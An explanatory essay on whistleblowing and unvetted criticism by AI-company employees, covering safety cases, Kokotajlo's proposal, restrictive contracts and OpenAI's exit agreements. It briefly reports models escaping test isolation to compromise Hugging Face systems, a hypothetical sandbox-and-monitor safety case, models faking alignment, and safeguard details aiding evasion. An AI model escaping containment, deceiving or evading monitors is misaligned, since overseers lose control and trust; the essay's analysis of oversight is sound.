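# Whistleblowing and Public Criticism by Employees of AI Developers

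## What employees know and how it can leave the company

People who work for AI developers, the companies that train large AI models, sometimes come to believe that their employer is putting others at risk. Some tell a manager, a regulator or a reporter, and many presumably keep it to themselves. Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Unvetted criticism is public criticism of an employer by a current employee who has not asked the employer to clear it first. It has drawn attention partly because Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed that developers publish their arguments for why their systems are safe and let staff criticise those arguments in public without prior approval. Whether anyone would dare to criticise their employer this way depends on contracts, companies' complaint channels and employment law.

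### What only insiders can see

Most of what the public knows about an AI developer comes from the developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, cites an index that scored 14 developers on openness in 2024. They averaged 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about what they did to reduce those risks. Outsiders also could not tell whether leading developers used several standard protections, such as access controls and insider-threat detection, for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The staff who arrange a test of a model know how long the testers had, how much access they got and whether the developer was paying them, and a published result means little to a reader who doesn't know these things.

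Once a model is on sale, users complain about its faults, researchers probe it, and competitors compare it with their own. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a model used only inside the company gets none of this outside scrutiny. It may also run with fewer restrictions. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and a company can let an internal model change its code or launch training runs. Regulators have no independent way to find out which of these models exist. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data.

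The gap between internal and public models currently seems wide. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) cites more than two dozen sources in reporting that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources described models that were hard to contain in internal tests, and said many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, which would leave even fewer people able to check them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Nobody outside the companies can examine the models, so readers have to take the sources' word for much of this.

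Insiders are also the first to notice when testing is rushed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, describes emails in which two employees told top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to keep the release on schedule. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that during internal cybersecurity tests, the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company.

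In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, wrote that people in their line of work "see risks before anyone else". They have an interest in saying so, but the history of whistleblowing gives them some support. In the cases behind *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), at least 90% of the whistleblowers were employees of the organisation at fault. Outsiders can find problems too if a company gives them the access that employees already have. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) mentions David Rein of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

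### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and carmakers, hospitals and others have since adopted it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the scope within which it holds, the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, and the evidence for those arguments. Readers start by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to convince them otherwise. The developer must therefore explain why passing a set of tests means that the risk is acceptable, which a list of completed tests does not do.

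Suppose a developer wants its engineers to leave a new coding model running overnight on company machines that have no internet connection. The developer claims that this will not damage anyone else's computers. It argues that the model is not skilled enough to break into a well-defended network; that if it is, the sealed environment in which it runs (a "sandbox") will contain it; and that if it escapes the sandbox, a monitoring program will alert an engineer in time to shut it down. As evidence, the developer reports that the model solved 3 of 40 hacking exercises, that hired testers spent two weeks trying to escape the sandbox and failed, and that the monitoring program caught 97 of 100 harmful actions that staff had planted.

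An engineer on the project might know that this is less reasonable than it looks. For example, she might know that every hacking exercise stopped after two hours, while the model will run for twelve, and that the company rebuilt the sandbox after the testing ended.

Feakins and colleagues would probably consider it a deeper fault that all of the example's evidence comes from the end of the process. They think AI safety cases mostly argue that the developer looked for bad behaviour before release and did not find any. They write that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their design, not because test planes fail to crash. They also warn of "paper safety", where the safety case merely approves a decision that managers have already made. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence from any industry that safety cases work, although most practitioners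 consider them effective.

AI developers are still working out how to document safety. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any further frontier training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". According to Bu (卜), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the same guidelines have another team member write a dissenting report looking for flaws in each safety case, and the training team has to answer it. Each of the senior leaders who then review the case can veto the training run. OpenAI has thus accepted that a safety case needs a critic, though letting that critic speak in public is a further step. Other developers publish risk reports that often serve the same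 purpose as a safety case.

### Whistleblowing and unvetted criticism

Suppose the developer in the example publishes its safety case, including the two-hour limit on the hacking exercises. The engineer then writes on her own website that two-hour tests reveal little about a model that runs all night. This is unvetted criticism. She is judging a document that everyone can read, so she has disclosed nothing. Any reader could have made the same point, though few would have thought of it.

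If the published version leaves out the limit and she tells a regulator about it, she is blowing the whistle, because she is passing a hidden fact to someone who can act on it. The company may have a legitimate interest in keeping some hidden facts private, so the dispute is over which facts can be disclosed and to whom. With unvetted criticism, the company's interest is in protecting its reputation, and perhaps in speaking with one voice, rather than in keeping a secret.

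The law also treats disclosing information differently from criticizing what a company has published. Whistleblower statutes cover disclosures, mostly of lawbreaking, and a weak argument in a published document usually breaks no law. Even serious disclosures can go unprotected. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may be dangerous but legal.

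It can be hard to separate an opinion from a leak. If the engineer who built the sandbox writes "I would not rely on it", she is stating an opinion, but readers will assume she knows something they don't. Her employer could fairly call that a leak by implication, and she could fairly answer that it is her professional judgement. This problem comes up less often when a published safety case contains more detail, because critics can cite it. That is presumably why Kokotajlo's proposal pairs publication with the freedom to criticise.

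### Kinds of information and who receives it

In 2024, current and former employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", asking the companies for four commitments on employee speech. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders distinguishes the kinds of information that such speech can contain.

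Employees can most easily share public facts about the company and their own opinions, as long as those opinions reveal nothing confidential.

Saunders defines confidential facts as any non-public information about the company. This very broad definition covers internal discussions, as well as safety work that gives the company no commercial edge. Saunders imagines a company whose staff openly tell one another that they do not care whether its systems make fair decisions. An employee bound to confidentiality could not repeat this outside the company, even though it reveals nothing about how the technology works.

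Trade secrets are one kind of confidential information. Saunders limits them to information about how a company's systems work that would let another organisation copy them and so weaken the company's competitive position. The legal definition is wider and can cover anything that is valuable because competitors lack it, provided the owner takes steps to keep it secret. Companies can therefore use trade secrecy to avoid scrutiny. In the law review article *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal (2019) notes that courts have often refused to let defendants see the source code of software that produced the evidence against them. She sees whistleblowers as a partial remedy.

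Some information is dangerous in itself, a category that Saunders does not define. In the invented example, it would include the three planted actions that the monitor missed, because describing them in public would show an attacker how to get past the monitor. Charnock and colleagues add that details of safeguards could also help a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developer did not intend) evade them. Such information may have no commercial value, and it may be exactly what the employee wants to warn about.

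Much also depends on who receives the information. Managers and the board can fix a problem fastest, but they also have reasons to play it down. Saunders describes a bad hotline as one that leads to a single board member, who can work out who is calling and keep the matter quiet. Regulators have legal powers, though not always over the risk in question, and they may lack the expertise to judge it. Saunders would therefore add an independent expert body with a duty to protect confidential information and enough standing to announce that it had received worrying reports, without giving details. Charnock and colleagues describe a related arrangement, in which Anthropic gave METR internal materials and answered its questions for a report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. Anthropic did this voluntarily, however, and an employee with a complaint cannot count on the same arrangement.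 Information is hardest to take back once it reaches the public, which includes the journalists and academics who, as Bommasani and colleagues observe, are often the first to identify harms from technology.

| | Managers and board | Regulators | Independent expert body | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion and public facts | Little dispute in principle; fear of retaliation remains | Little dispute | Little dispute | Disputed: may the employer demand prior approval or forbid criticism? |
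| Confidential facts | Little dispute, if the channel is trustworthy | Disputed where the danger breaks no law | Disputed: who appoints the body, and may staff approach it directly? | The sharpest dispute |
| Trade secrets | Normal for staff who already have access | Possible where the regulator must keep them secret | Disputed, even with a duty of secrecy | Broad agreement against disclosure; dispute over what counts as a trade secret |
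| Information dangerous in itself | Normal, on a need-to-know basis | Secure channels only | Secure channels and relevant expertise only | Broad agreement against details; dispute over how much to say in outline |

Charnock and colleagues would settle many of these disputes by giving summaries to the public and sending sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties through secure channels. For instance, a developer could publish the approximate share of computing power that its internal models use and give the exact numbers only to auditors. This seems sensible, but the company still writes the summary, and an employee who finds it misleading may need confidential facts to show why.

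### What an employer can do to someone who speaks

The First Amendment to the US Constitution mostly does not protect employees of private companies from being fired for what they say, though many Americans assume it does. It restricts only the government. The government cannot prosecute an engineer for her opinion of a safety case, but the amendment does not stop her employer from dismissing her for it. Public employees have more protection. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), the Supreme Court sided with a teacher whose school board had fired him for criticising its spending in a letter to a newspaper. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic cannot rely on that ruling against their employer. A few states go further than the Constitution. Connecticut, for example, lets private employees sue if they are disciplined for speech that the First Amendment would protect against the government,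 provided the speech does not substantially interfere with their work.

Employment is at will by default in every US state except Montana. Either side can end the job at any time, for any reason or none, unless a contract or law restricts this. Statutes forbid dismissal for some reasons, such as race, and protect certain disclosures. Outside those exceptions, a company can dismiss an employee over a post it dislikes without showing that she got anything wrong.

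She may also have a great deal of money at stake. AI developers pay much of their staff's compensation in equity, which employees typically earn, or "vest", in instalments over several years. An employee who is dismissed normally loses whatever has not yet vested. Contract terms can also put vested equity at risk, even though the employee has already earned it. Saunders recalls that OpenAI threatened to cancel the vested equity of departing staff who would not sign a promise not to disparage the company. Where shares do not trade on an exchange, employees can usually sell them only in sales that the company arranges, and if the company decides who may take part, it can prevent a critic from selling. Anthropic has gone public, which should in time let its staff sell on a market that the company does not control.

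## The case for and against public criticism without prior approval

Employees who could lose their jobs over a critical post will often ask permission first or say nothing. Kokotajlo, who runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, wants AI developers to stop requiring permission in one situation. He proposed this in the group's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* in April 2025.

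He worded the proposal as a promise a company could make. The company would "present and keep up to date a 'safety case' document", with supporting documents, to tell the public why it thinks it is not endangering them, and would welcome comments. It would also urge its staff to post their own opinions of the document on Twitter, favourable or not, and they would not have "to get said tweets vetted by us first".

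This promise is narrower than it may sound, because it would let the engineer in the earlier example comment on the two-hour limit only if the published safety case mentioned it. It also doesn't cover what happens after she posts. A company that encourages criticism presumably should not punish it, but the company could keep this promise as worded and still pass her over for promotion.

Kokotajlo proposed the promise as part of a package. He also wanted companies to publish the scores of their best internal models once those models passed certain benchmarks, and to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use. He called the package his "current stab" at a recommendation and was less sure of it than of the problem it was meant to solve.

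### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo's argument starts from a prediction that AI companies will become more secretive. He thinks there is a good chance that, before 2030, a company will train artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. In 2025 he guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after they first had it. He expected this delay to grow because company leaders would fear a public backlash, faster rivals and perhaps a government shutdown. Mills's report that OpenAI and Anthropic hold models far stronger than their public ones fits this prediction, though it doesn't show that the delay has grown.

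Under such secrecy, a few dozen people would check whether the strongest system was safe. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo compares the first group to the Manhattan Project physicists who had to work out whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. The physicists could at least do calculations, whereas he expects AI developers to rely mostly on speculation.

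He doesn't trust the small group to judge fairly. In The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, a podcast interview, he said that people fighting to be first to market have to tell themselves that winning is good for the world, and so they underestimate the risks. He considers this a normal human failing that affects the whole industry. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who appeared with him, called the companies fairly responsible but agreed that they have an incentive to treat safety as something they can patch as they go.

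SpaceX improves its rockets by launching an unmanned test rocket, watching it explode, correcting its simulations and trying again. Kokotajlo thinks this is also the right way to develop AI until the systems become capable enough to hide their faults. If staff catch a model lying and train it until they catch no more lies, they may have made it honest or just better at lying, and the two look alike from the outside. If the company then puts the model in charge of its research, it may not get a second try, so somebody has to find the mistake in the reasoning beforehand.

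Kokotajlo estimates that the additional readers under his package would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. The same few people would still make the decisions, but they would hear from a much wider range of critics first.

The remaining worry is that rivals would also read the documents. Kokotajlo used to oppose openness for this reason. He now believes that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and that the Chinese government will find out what American companies are doing whether or not the American public does. He points out that Stalin was kept informed about the Manhattan Project by his spies while it was hidden from Congress.

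The argument for publishing safety cases seems stronger than the argument for letting staff criticise them. Kokotajlo shows no calculation behind the figure of 10 to 1,000, and most of the extra brainpower would come from outsiders with access to the models. Employees who comment on a safety case add hardly any, since they already work at the company, but they can show outsiders where to look. An engineer who writes "look at how long the tests ran" could save an outside researcher weeks of searching a 200-page document for problems.

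Employees who speak publicly can also show that the experts disagree. Kokotajlo recalls raising the problem of models that pretend to be aligned over lunch at OpenAI. Some colleagues took it seriously but expected to solve it in time, and others thought it silly. He wished that academics could have joined the conversation. He describes a process for improving safety cases in which the public raises a concern and the company's PR team asks the researchers for an answer, then publishes it. A researcher who thought the answer was poor would need another way to say so.

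### Earlier proposals

Kokotajlo and Ball had already agreed on a set of transparency measures in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). The two had disagreed over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had just vetoed. They proposed that:

- a developer tell the public when it first observes a major new capability, without explaining how it got there;
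- developers publish the documents that set out how their models should behave;
- developers publish their safety cases, with redactions where necessary, and without needing a regulator's approval;
- the law protect whistleblowers, with SB 1047's provisions as a starting point.

Companies could adopt these measures voluntarily, or governments could require them. Ball hoped better public information would make heavy regulation less necessary, while Kokotajlo hoped it would lead to better regulation.

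The op-ed does not propose that companies let staff criticise safety cases, but Ball said in the podcast that researchers should be able to speak more candidly in a personal capacity, as long as they reveal no intellectual property. Both men opposed legal protection for employees who publish a company's intellectual property, and preferred that whistleblowers take such evidence privately to a government body.

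The signatories of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the open letter of June 2024, wanted more than this. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough, since governments had not yet regulated many of the risks that worried them. A company that accepted their four principles would:

1. neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not touch anyone's vested equity in retaliation for such criticism;
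2. set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
3. support "a culture of open criticism", in which staff may raise concerns about risk with any of these bodies or with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets;
4. not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

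The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should try it first. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to take their concerns to the public.

The letter covers confidential facts and retaliation, which Kokotajlo's later proposal does not. The letter is less clear about prior approval. A company could say it supports open criticism and still ask every critic to submit a draft. Saunders, who signed the letter, gives an example of how such a promise can fail: a company invites staff to post about its safety work once a month, "warts and all", and quietly reprimands anyone who posts something negative. He adds that employees' praise means little if they can say nothing else in public.

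Thirteen people signed, six of them anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, OpenAI responded that "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline".

Some sympathetic readers were disappointed. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) complained that the group offered few details. Kokotajlo's only specific charge in that day's New York Times story was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer allowed that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges seemed thin. That is plausible, but readers could not tell whether the group was forbidden to give details or had none to give. Platformer also complained that such letters contain little about what safe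 development would look like in practice, an omission for which confidentiality agreements are a weaker excuse.

### What silence tells outsiders

Suppose a developer publishes a safety case and no employee objects. How much this should reassure anyone depends on what employees would have done if they had found a flaw. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate this. The numbers here are invented.

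Suppose 20 of every 100 safety cases contain a serious flaw, and staff are free to speak. When a case is flawed, there is a 70% chance that at least one employee objects in public. When it is sound, the chance is still 20%, because people make mistakes and some have grudges.

Of the 20 flawed cases, 14 draw an objection and 6 do not. Of the 80 sound cases, 16 draw an objection and 64 do not. Silence therefore follows 70 cases, of which 6 are flawed:

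P(flaw | silence) = (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.06 / 0.70 ≈ 9%

An objection follows the other 30 cases, of which 14 are flawed:

P(flaw | objection) = (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.14 / 0.30 ≈ 47%

Silence has cut the chance of a flaw by more than half, and an objection has more than doubled it.

Now suppose the company vets every post and lets through only 5% of objections, whether or not they are right. An objection then appears in 3.5% of flawed cases and 1% of sound ones. If no objection appears, the chance of a flaw is 0.193 / 0.985, or about 20%, the same as at the start. An objection that gets through is as informative as before, but only 1 or 2 cases in 100 produce one. If outsiders investigate whenever they see an objection, they will look into 14 of the 20 flawed cases when staff are free to speak, and on average fewer than one when the company vets posts.

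A chilling effect that stops 95% of objections before anyone writes them does the same damage as vetting that blocks 95% of them. It may even be worse, because outsiders can find out about a rule more easily than about fear. A reader who wrongly believes that staff speak freely will take silence to mean a 9% chance of a flaw when the true figure is about 20%. Whatever OpenAI's reasons for dismissing three safety researchers in October 2026, the dismissals have probably made some of their former colleagues more careful.

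The table shows what happens when the assumptions change. The chance of a flaw is 20% at the start in every row.

| Situation | Chance of an objection if the case is flawed | Chance of an objection if it is sound | Chance of a flaw after silence | Chance of a flaw after an objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff speak freely | 70% | 20% | 9% | 47% |
| Fear stops half of all objections | 35% | 10% | 15% | 47% |
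| Vetting or fear stops 95% | 3.5% | 1% | 20% | 47% |
| Vetting stops 99% of objections to flawed cases and 80% of objections to sound ones | 0.7% | 4% | 21% | 4% |
| Staff miss most flaws | 30% | 20% | 18% | 27% |
| Someone almost always objects | 95% | 86% | 8% | 22% |

How much people can infer about a safety case from staff objections, or from staff silence, depends on how much more often staff object to flawed cases than to sound ones. If a company splits its work among teams that cannot see what the others are doing, staff will miss more flaws, and their silence will be weaker evidence that the case is sound. If vetting stops mainly the damaging objections, the few that the company approves will mostly be mistaken, so they become a sign that the safety case is sound.

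The example also treats an objection as a simple yes or no, but real objections usually come with reasons. Once the engineer has pointed to the two-hour limit, readers can look it up and ask the company why two hours was enough, without having to estimate how often engineers are right. The example therefore understates the value of public criticism. It probably overstates the value of silence, because people who are free to speak also keep quiet out of tiredness, loyalty or a dislike of social media.

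### What staff said about their own freedom

In 2025, employees of several developers used LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, to discuss how freely they could speak. Two contributors had urged safety staff to say publicly if they would prefer a ban on AGI to the current race, and to press their employers to allow such statements.

An OpenAI researcher replied that he had repeatedly said publicly that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe is very bad. Another commenter disagreed with much of the post but supported him in speaking his mind, and wanted OpenAI and other developers to have a culture where staff feel free to do the same. Someone who works on making Anthropic's models more capable called the world's approach to AI incredibly reckless. This person regularly voiced such views inside Anthropic with few social consequences,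 but did not expect the same at other companies.

A Google DeepMind researcher who had signed the 2024 letter believed that large companies care much more about interviews given without permission than about a provocative post. Their communications departments often insist on the right to edit a podcast before it comes out, and an employee who causes trouble may stop getting permission. An employee would probably be dismissed only after repeated defiance. The researcher worried more that senior managers would come to see safety staff as troublemakers and stop listening to them. For someone who hopes to change a company from within, that could be worse than an official reprimand.

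A former OpenAI researcher recalled a vague fear of speaking publicly, even during a period when they hardly cared whether they stayed. Looking back, they often couldn't name anything concrete they had been afraid of.

Some outsiders thought that the reticence misleads people, because politicians look to the companies' own scientists for signs of alarm and, when they hear only cheerful technical talk, conclude that the scientists have things under control. The DeepMind researcher answered that audiences should never assume that someone who represents a large company is speaking freely, which implies that they should not take silence as reassurance.

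If these accounts are typical, employees can already post a good deal without approval, and formally ending vetting would change less than expected. It would matter more whether managers meant the encouragement that is supposed to come with it. But the accounts may well not be typical, because they come from a public forum and so leave out employees who were too frightened to post there.

### Objections and replies

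#### Leaks and security

Employees who post without prior review will sometimes reveal confidential information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, described the difficulty in his reply to *Asks for Anthropic*, a 2024 list of requests that included encouraging staff to share their views with outsiders. He felt free to share his views, but found it "absolutely exhausting" to avoid misleading anyone while also keeping the company's secrets. He asked readers to imagine a long conversation about AI risk in which they could reveal nothing they had learned from LessWrong. He routinely showed his comments to several colleagues and often rewrote them before posting.

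If the company ended prior approval, confidentiality agreements would remain in force, so it could still discipline someone who published a trade secret. Hatfield-Dodds could still ask colleagues for help, as he already does by choice. Anthropic's introductory courses on AI safety separate public from confidential material so that staff know what they can discuss with friends and family, and a detailed published safety case would serve the same purpose. Even so, staff could still reveal a secret by accident, and the company couldn't undo the disclosure.

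Redactions are a more awkward problem, because employees cannot publicly discuss a flaw in a redacted part of the safety case without leaking. The proposal therefore helps least with the most sensitive dangers, and staff would still need a private way to raise those with someone outside the company.

#### Quotation out of context

Hatfield-Dodds also expected people to take whatever he wrote out of context, call him a liar if he misremembered something, and leave him unable to correct it. He found the community around AI safety by far the most hostile he spent time in. The DeepMind researcher likewise imagined headlines about a "safety researcher at company A" saying something alarming.

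Some people who replied to Hatfield-Dodds were sympathetic. Others said that Anthropic was making decisions on everyone's behalf and owed people a clearer account of them. One had often heard that a decision by Anthropic would look better to anyone who knew what was happening behind the scenes, a claim outsiders cannot check.

Vetting protects the company from careless wording but does little to prevent misquotation, since a hostile reader can misquote an approved statement too. A short post about a published document, with a link to the relevant passage, is perhaps the least risky thing an employee could write.

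#### Lawsuits and investors

A post in which a developer's own engineer calls a safety test inadequate could help lawyers for injured customers or disappointed shareholders. Under the US federal rules of evidence, they can generally use an employee's statement about her own area of work against her employer. A disclaimer that she speaks only for herself may not prevent this. A critical post could also move the share price of a company that sells shares to the public, as Anthropic now does.

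However, vetting public criticism may not hide the engineer's doubts from a court. If the engineer also expressed them in an email, the other side can usually demand to see it once a lawsuit begins. One employee's dissent also does not turn a company's honest opinion into fraud. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a case about what companies tell investors when they sell shares, the Supreme Court considered a hypothetical company that said it believed its conduct was legal. The Court wrote that the statement would not be misleading just because it omitted one junior lawyer's doubts, if six senior colleagues had approved the conduct.

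A company that dismissed well-founded objections from many of its engineers would be in a weaker position, and arguably should be. Unvetted criticism would probably still raise legal costs, because opposing lawyers could use a post to work out which emails to request.

#### Less candour inside the company

People may say less in meetings if they think a colleague will write publicly about the subject. Managers may put less in writing, or keep likely critics away from important decisions. A developer that expects a public argument over every result may run fewer of the tests that could embarrass it.

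The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, raised a similar problem with whistleblower laws, which is that a company could protect itself by getting rid of the people most likely to speak. Kokotajlo thought this entirely possible. Ball called his support for such laws "a bet". He guessed that about 250 people matter at these companies, and hoped that many of them have integrity and are too valuable to lose. He also noted that companies are already restricting which staff can see what information for security reasons, so some of the damage will happen anyway. Public discussion might make up for part of that damage by bringing outside ideas to staff who can no longer talk freely across teams.

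Saunders thinks openness is also healthier for the company, because a small problem that staff can discuss does less harm than a cover-up that comes out later. That seems right for problems that would come out anyway. For other problems, it is hard to say how much candour a company would lose, and neither side offers much evidence. Limiting unvetted criticism to published documents should help, because staff would still not be allowed to repeat what a colleague said in a meeting.

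#### Criticism from people who know little about the matter

Reporters may treat any employee as an insider, including people who have never worked on the system they are criticising. A large workforce makes this problem worse. If a company has 2,000 employees and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly objecting to a sound safety case, there is an 86% chance that at least one of them will. The bottom row of the table describes roughly this situation, in which readers learn almost nothing from the mere existence of an objection.

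Readers would then have to judge objections by their reasons, which they can do because the document is published. Critics could help by saying which parts of the system they had worked on. The company can also reply, and a bad objection to a good safety case should be fairly easy to answer. But a busy safety team might still spend a lot of time answering bad objections.

#### The cost of going first

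If only one developer adopted the rule, reporters would have plenty of quotations from its unhappy engineers and none from its rivals'. Customers might conclude that the open company was the dangerous one. Few will do the arithmetic above and realize that they should conclude very little from the rivals' silence.

Publication can also help a company's competitors. A commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argued that Kokotajlo's measures, including letting staff describe how the company uses its models internally, would show rivals which research to pursue and help them raise money. Kokotajlo claims that rivals will find out anyway, but the commenter doubted that American companies spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. This is a good point, because Kokotajlo's claim is much more convincing for China than for another American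 company. The commenter also suggested that openness might put the more careful companies at a disadvantage, which matters if one would rather have information flow from reckless companies to careful ones than the reverse.

Another commenter replied that these are good reasons for a company not to act alone, but that one should judge the policy by what would happen if every company had to follow it. The questions then are whether a closer race would lead companies to spend less on safety, and whether the benefits of informing everyone else would outweigh this. The first commenter came to think that more transparency would probably increase spending on safety, but put the chance that public pressure would reduce it between 2% and 20%.

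A safety case can also leave out most of what a competitor would want, because explaining why a model is unlikely to cause a disaster seldom requires disclosing how to train it. An employee's criticism of the safety case reveals even less.

### Whether any developer has adopted the rule

No developer seems to have adopted Kokotajlo's full rule by December 2026, though companies do not publish everything they tell their staff about speaking in public. OpenAI now requires dissenting reports, but these go to the company's own leaders. Hatfield-Dodds's account suggests that in 2024 Anthropic's staff could already share their views if they kept its secrets and made clear that they were not speaking for the company. However, he was describing his own experience, and a new manager or bad press could change what staff feel able to say without anyone breaking a promise.

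## Contracts that restrict what employees may say

A developer could invite its staff to criticise a safety case even though contracts they signed years earlier forbid it. People who join an AI company normally sign a confidentiality agreement and agree to follow company policies, which may include rules on talking to the press. Some also agree to take any dispute to private arbitration. When they leave, the company may ask them to sign another agreement.

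### How the restrictions work

A confidentiality agreement forbids an employee from revealing non-public information, often long after she has left. If the published safety case in the earlier example leaves out the two-hour limit on the hacking exercises, the engineer cannot mention it. She can still write that she finds the tests unconvincing, but readers will have little reason to believe her.

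A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism even when the critic relies only on public facts, so the engineer would break it by quoting the two-hour limit from the published document and calling it too short. Companies mostly put these clauses into the agreements people sign when they leave. In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 LessWrong post that Adam Scholl co-wrote, a former OpenAI employee who had moved to METR explained that confidentiality agreements already rule out criticism based on what someone saw inside the company. A non-disparagement clause therefore matters only for criticism based on public information, such as comments on a published safety case.

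To enforce a contract that restricts what an employee may say, a company ordinarily has to sue and prove that it lost something, which is slow and looks bad. If it controls the employee's equity, it can withhold the money instead, and she has to sue to get it. It can do this without cancelling her shares, by excluding her from tender offers, the share sales it arranges for staff. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, warn that a court might treat the value of such shares as speculative. They want Congress to name equity clawbacks explicitly as a form of retaliation.

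An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Arbitration has no jury, usually no public record and very little chance of appeal. Other employees with the same complaint may never hear about the case. An arbitrator can also order someone to stop speaking while the case continues, which American judges are reluctant to do because of the First Amendment.

Rules requiring prior approval of public statements usually appear in a handbook or media policy, and the penalty for breaking them is discipline or dismissal. A company could approve every request and still discourage most criticism, because employees must show it their drafts first.

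Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The office found that sweeping non-disclosure agreements discourage people from reporting problems even when the agreements are unenforceable, because the people who signed them don't know they can't be enforced.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* reports that from at least 2017, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. They also had to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever". Anyone who broke these promises became liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit.

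In 2017 OpenAI was a non-profit with no equity to give, but staff who left after 2019 stood to lose a great deal. Their equity documents required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose their vested units, OpenAI's version of shares. A general release is normally a promise not to sue over things that have already happened, so employees who read the requirement when they joined had little reason to worry. They learned only when they left that OpenAI's release also contained the lifelong ban on criticism.

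In at least two cases, OpenAI gave the departing employee only seven days to sign the agreement. When one of them asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing could affect their equity. One former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. The company then stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him instead that he could not take part in future tender offers.

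Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 and did not sign. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, reprints a statement in which he recalled that he and his wife "thought hard about it" and decided that his freedom to speak was worth more than the equity. He told OpenAI that he considered the policy unethical. On May 11, in a LessWrong discussion started by simeon c, he put the cost at probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets put the sum at between $1.7 million and $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

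The comment spread widely, and on May 17 Kelsey Piper of Vox published an account of the exit agreements. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and said he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* describes the documents that Vox obtained a few days later, some of them signed by Altman and other senior executives. The executives may not have read every clause they signed, but the separation letter stated the 60-day condition plainly, and a document that Altman signed in 2023 gave the company discretion to reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero.

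On May 23 OpenAI reversed the policy. It wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company would also drop the clause from its exit papers and release people from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". A mutual clause also stops the company from criticising the employee. Senior people are presumably the most likely to have negotiated one, so the exception may have kept some of the best-informed people quiet.

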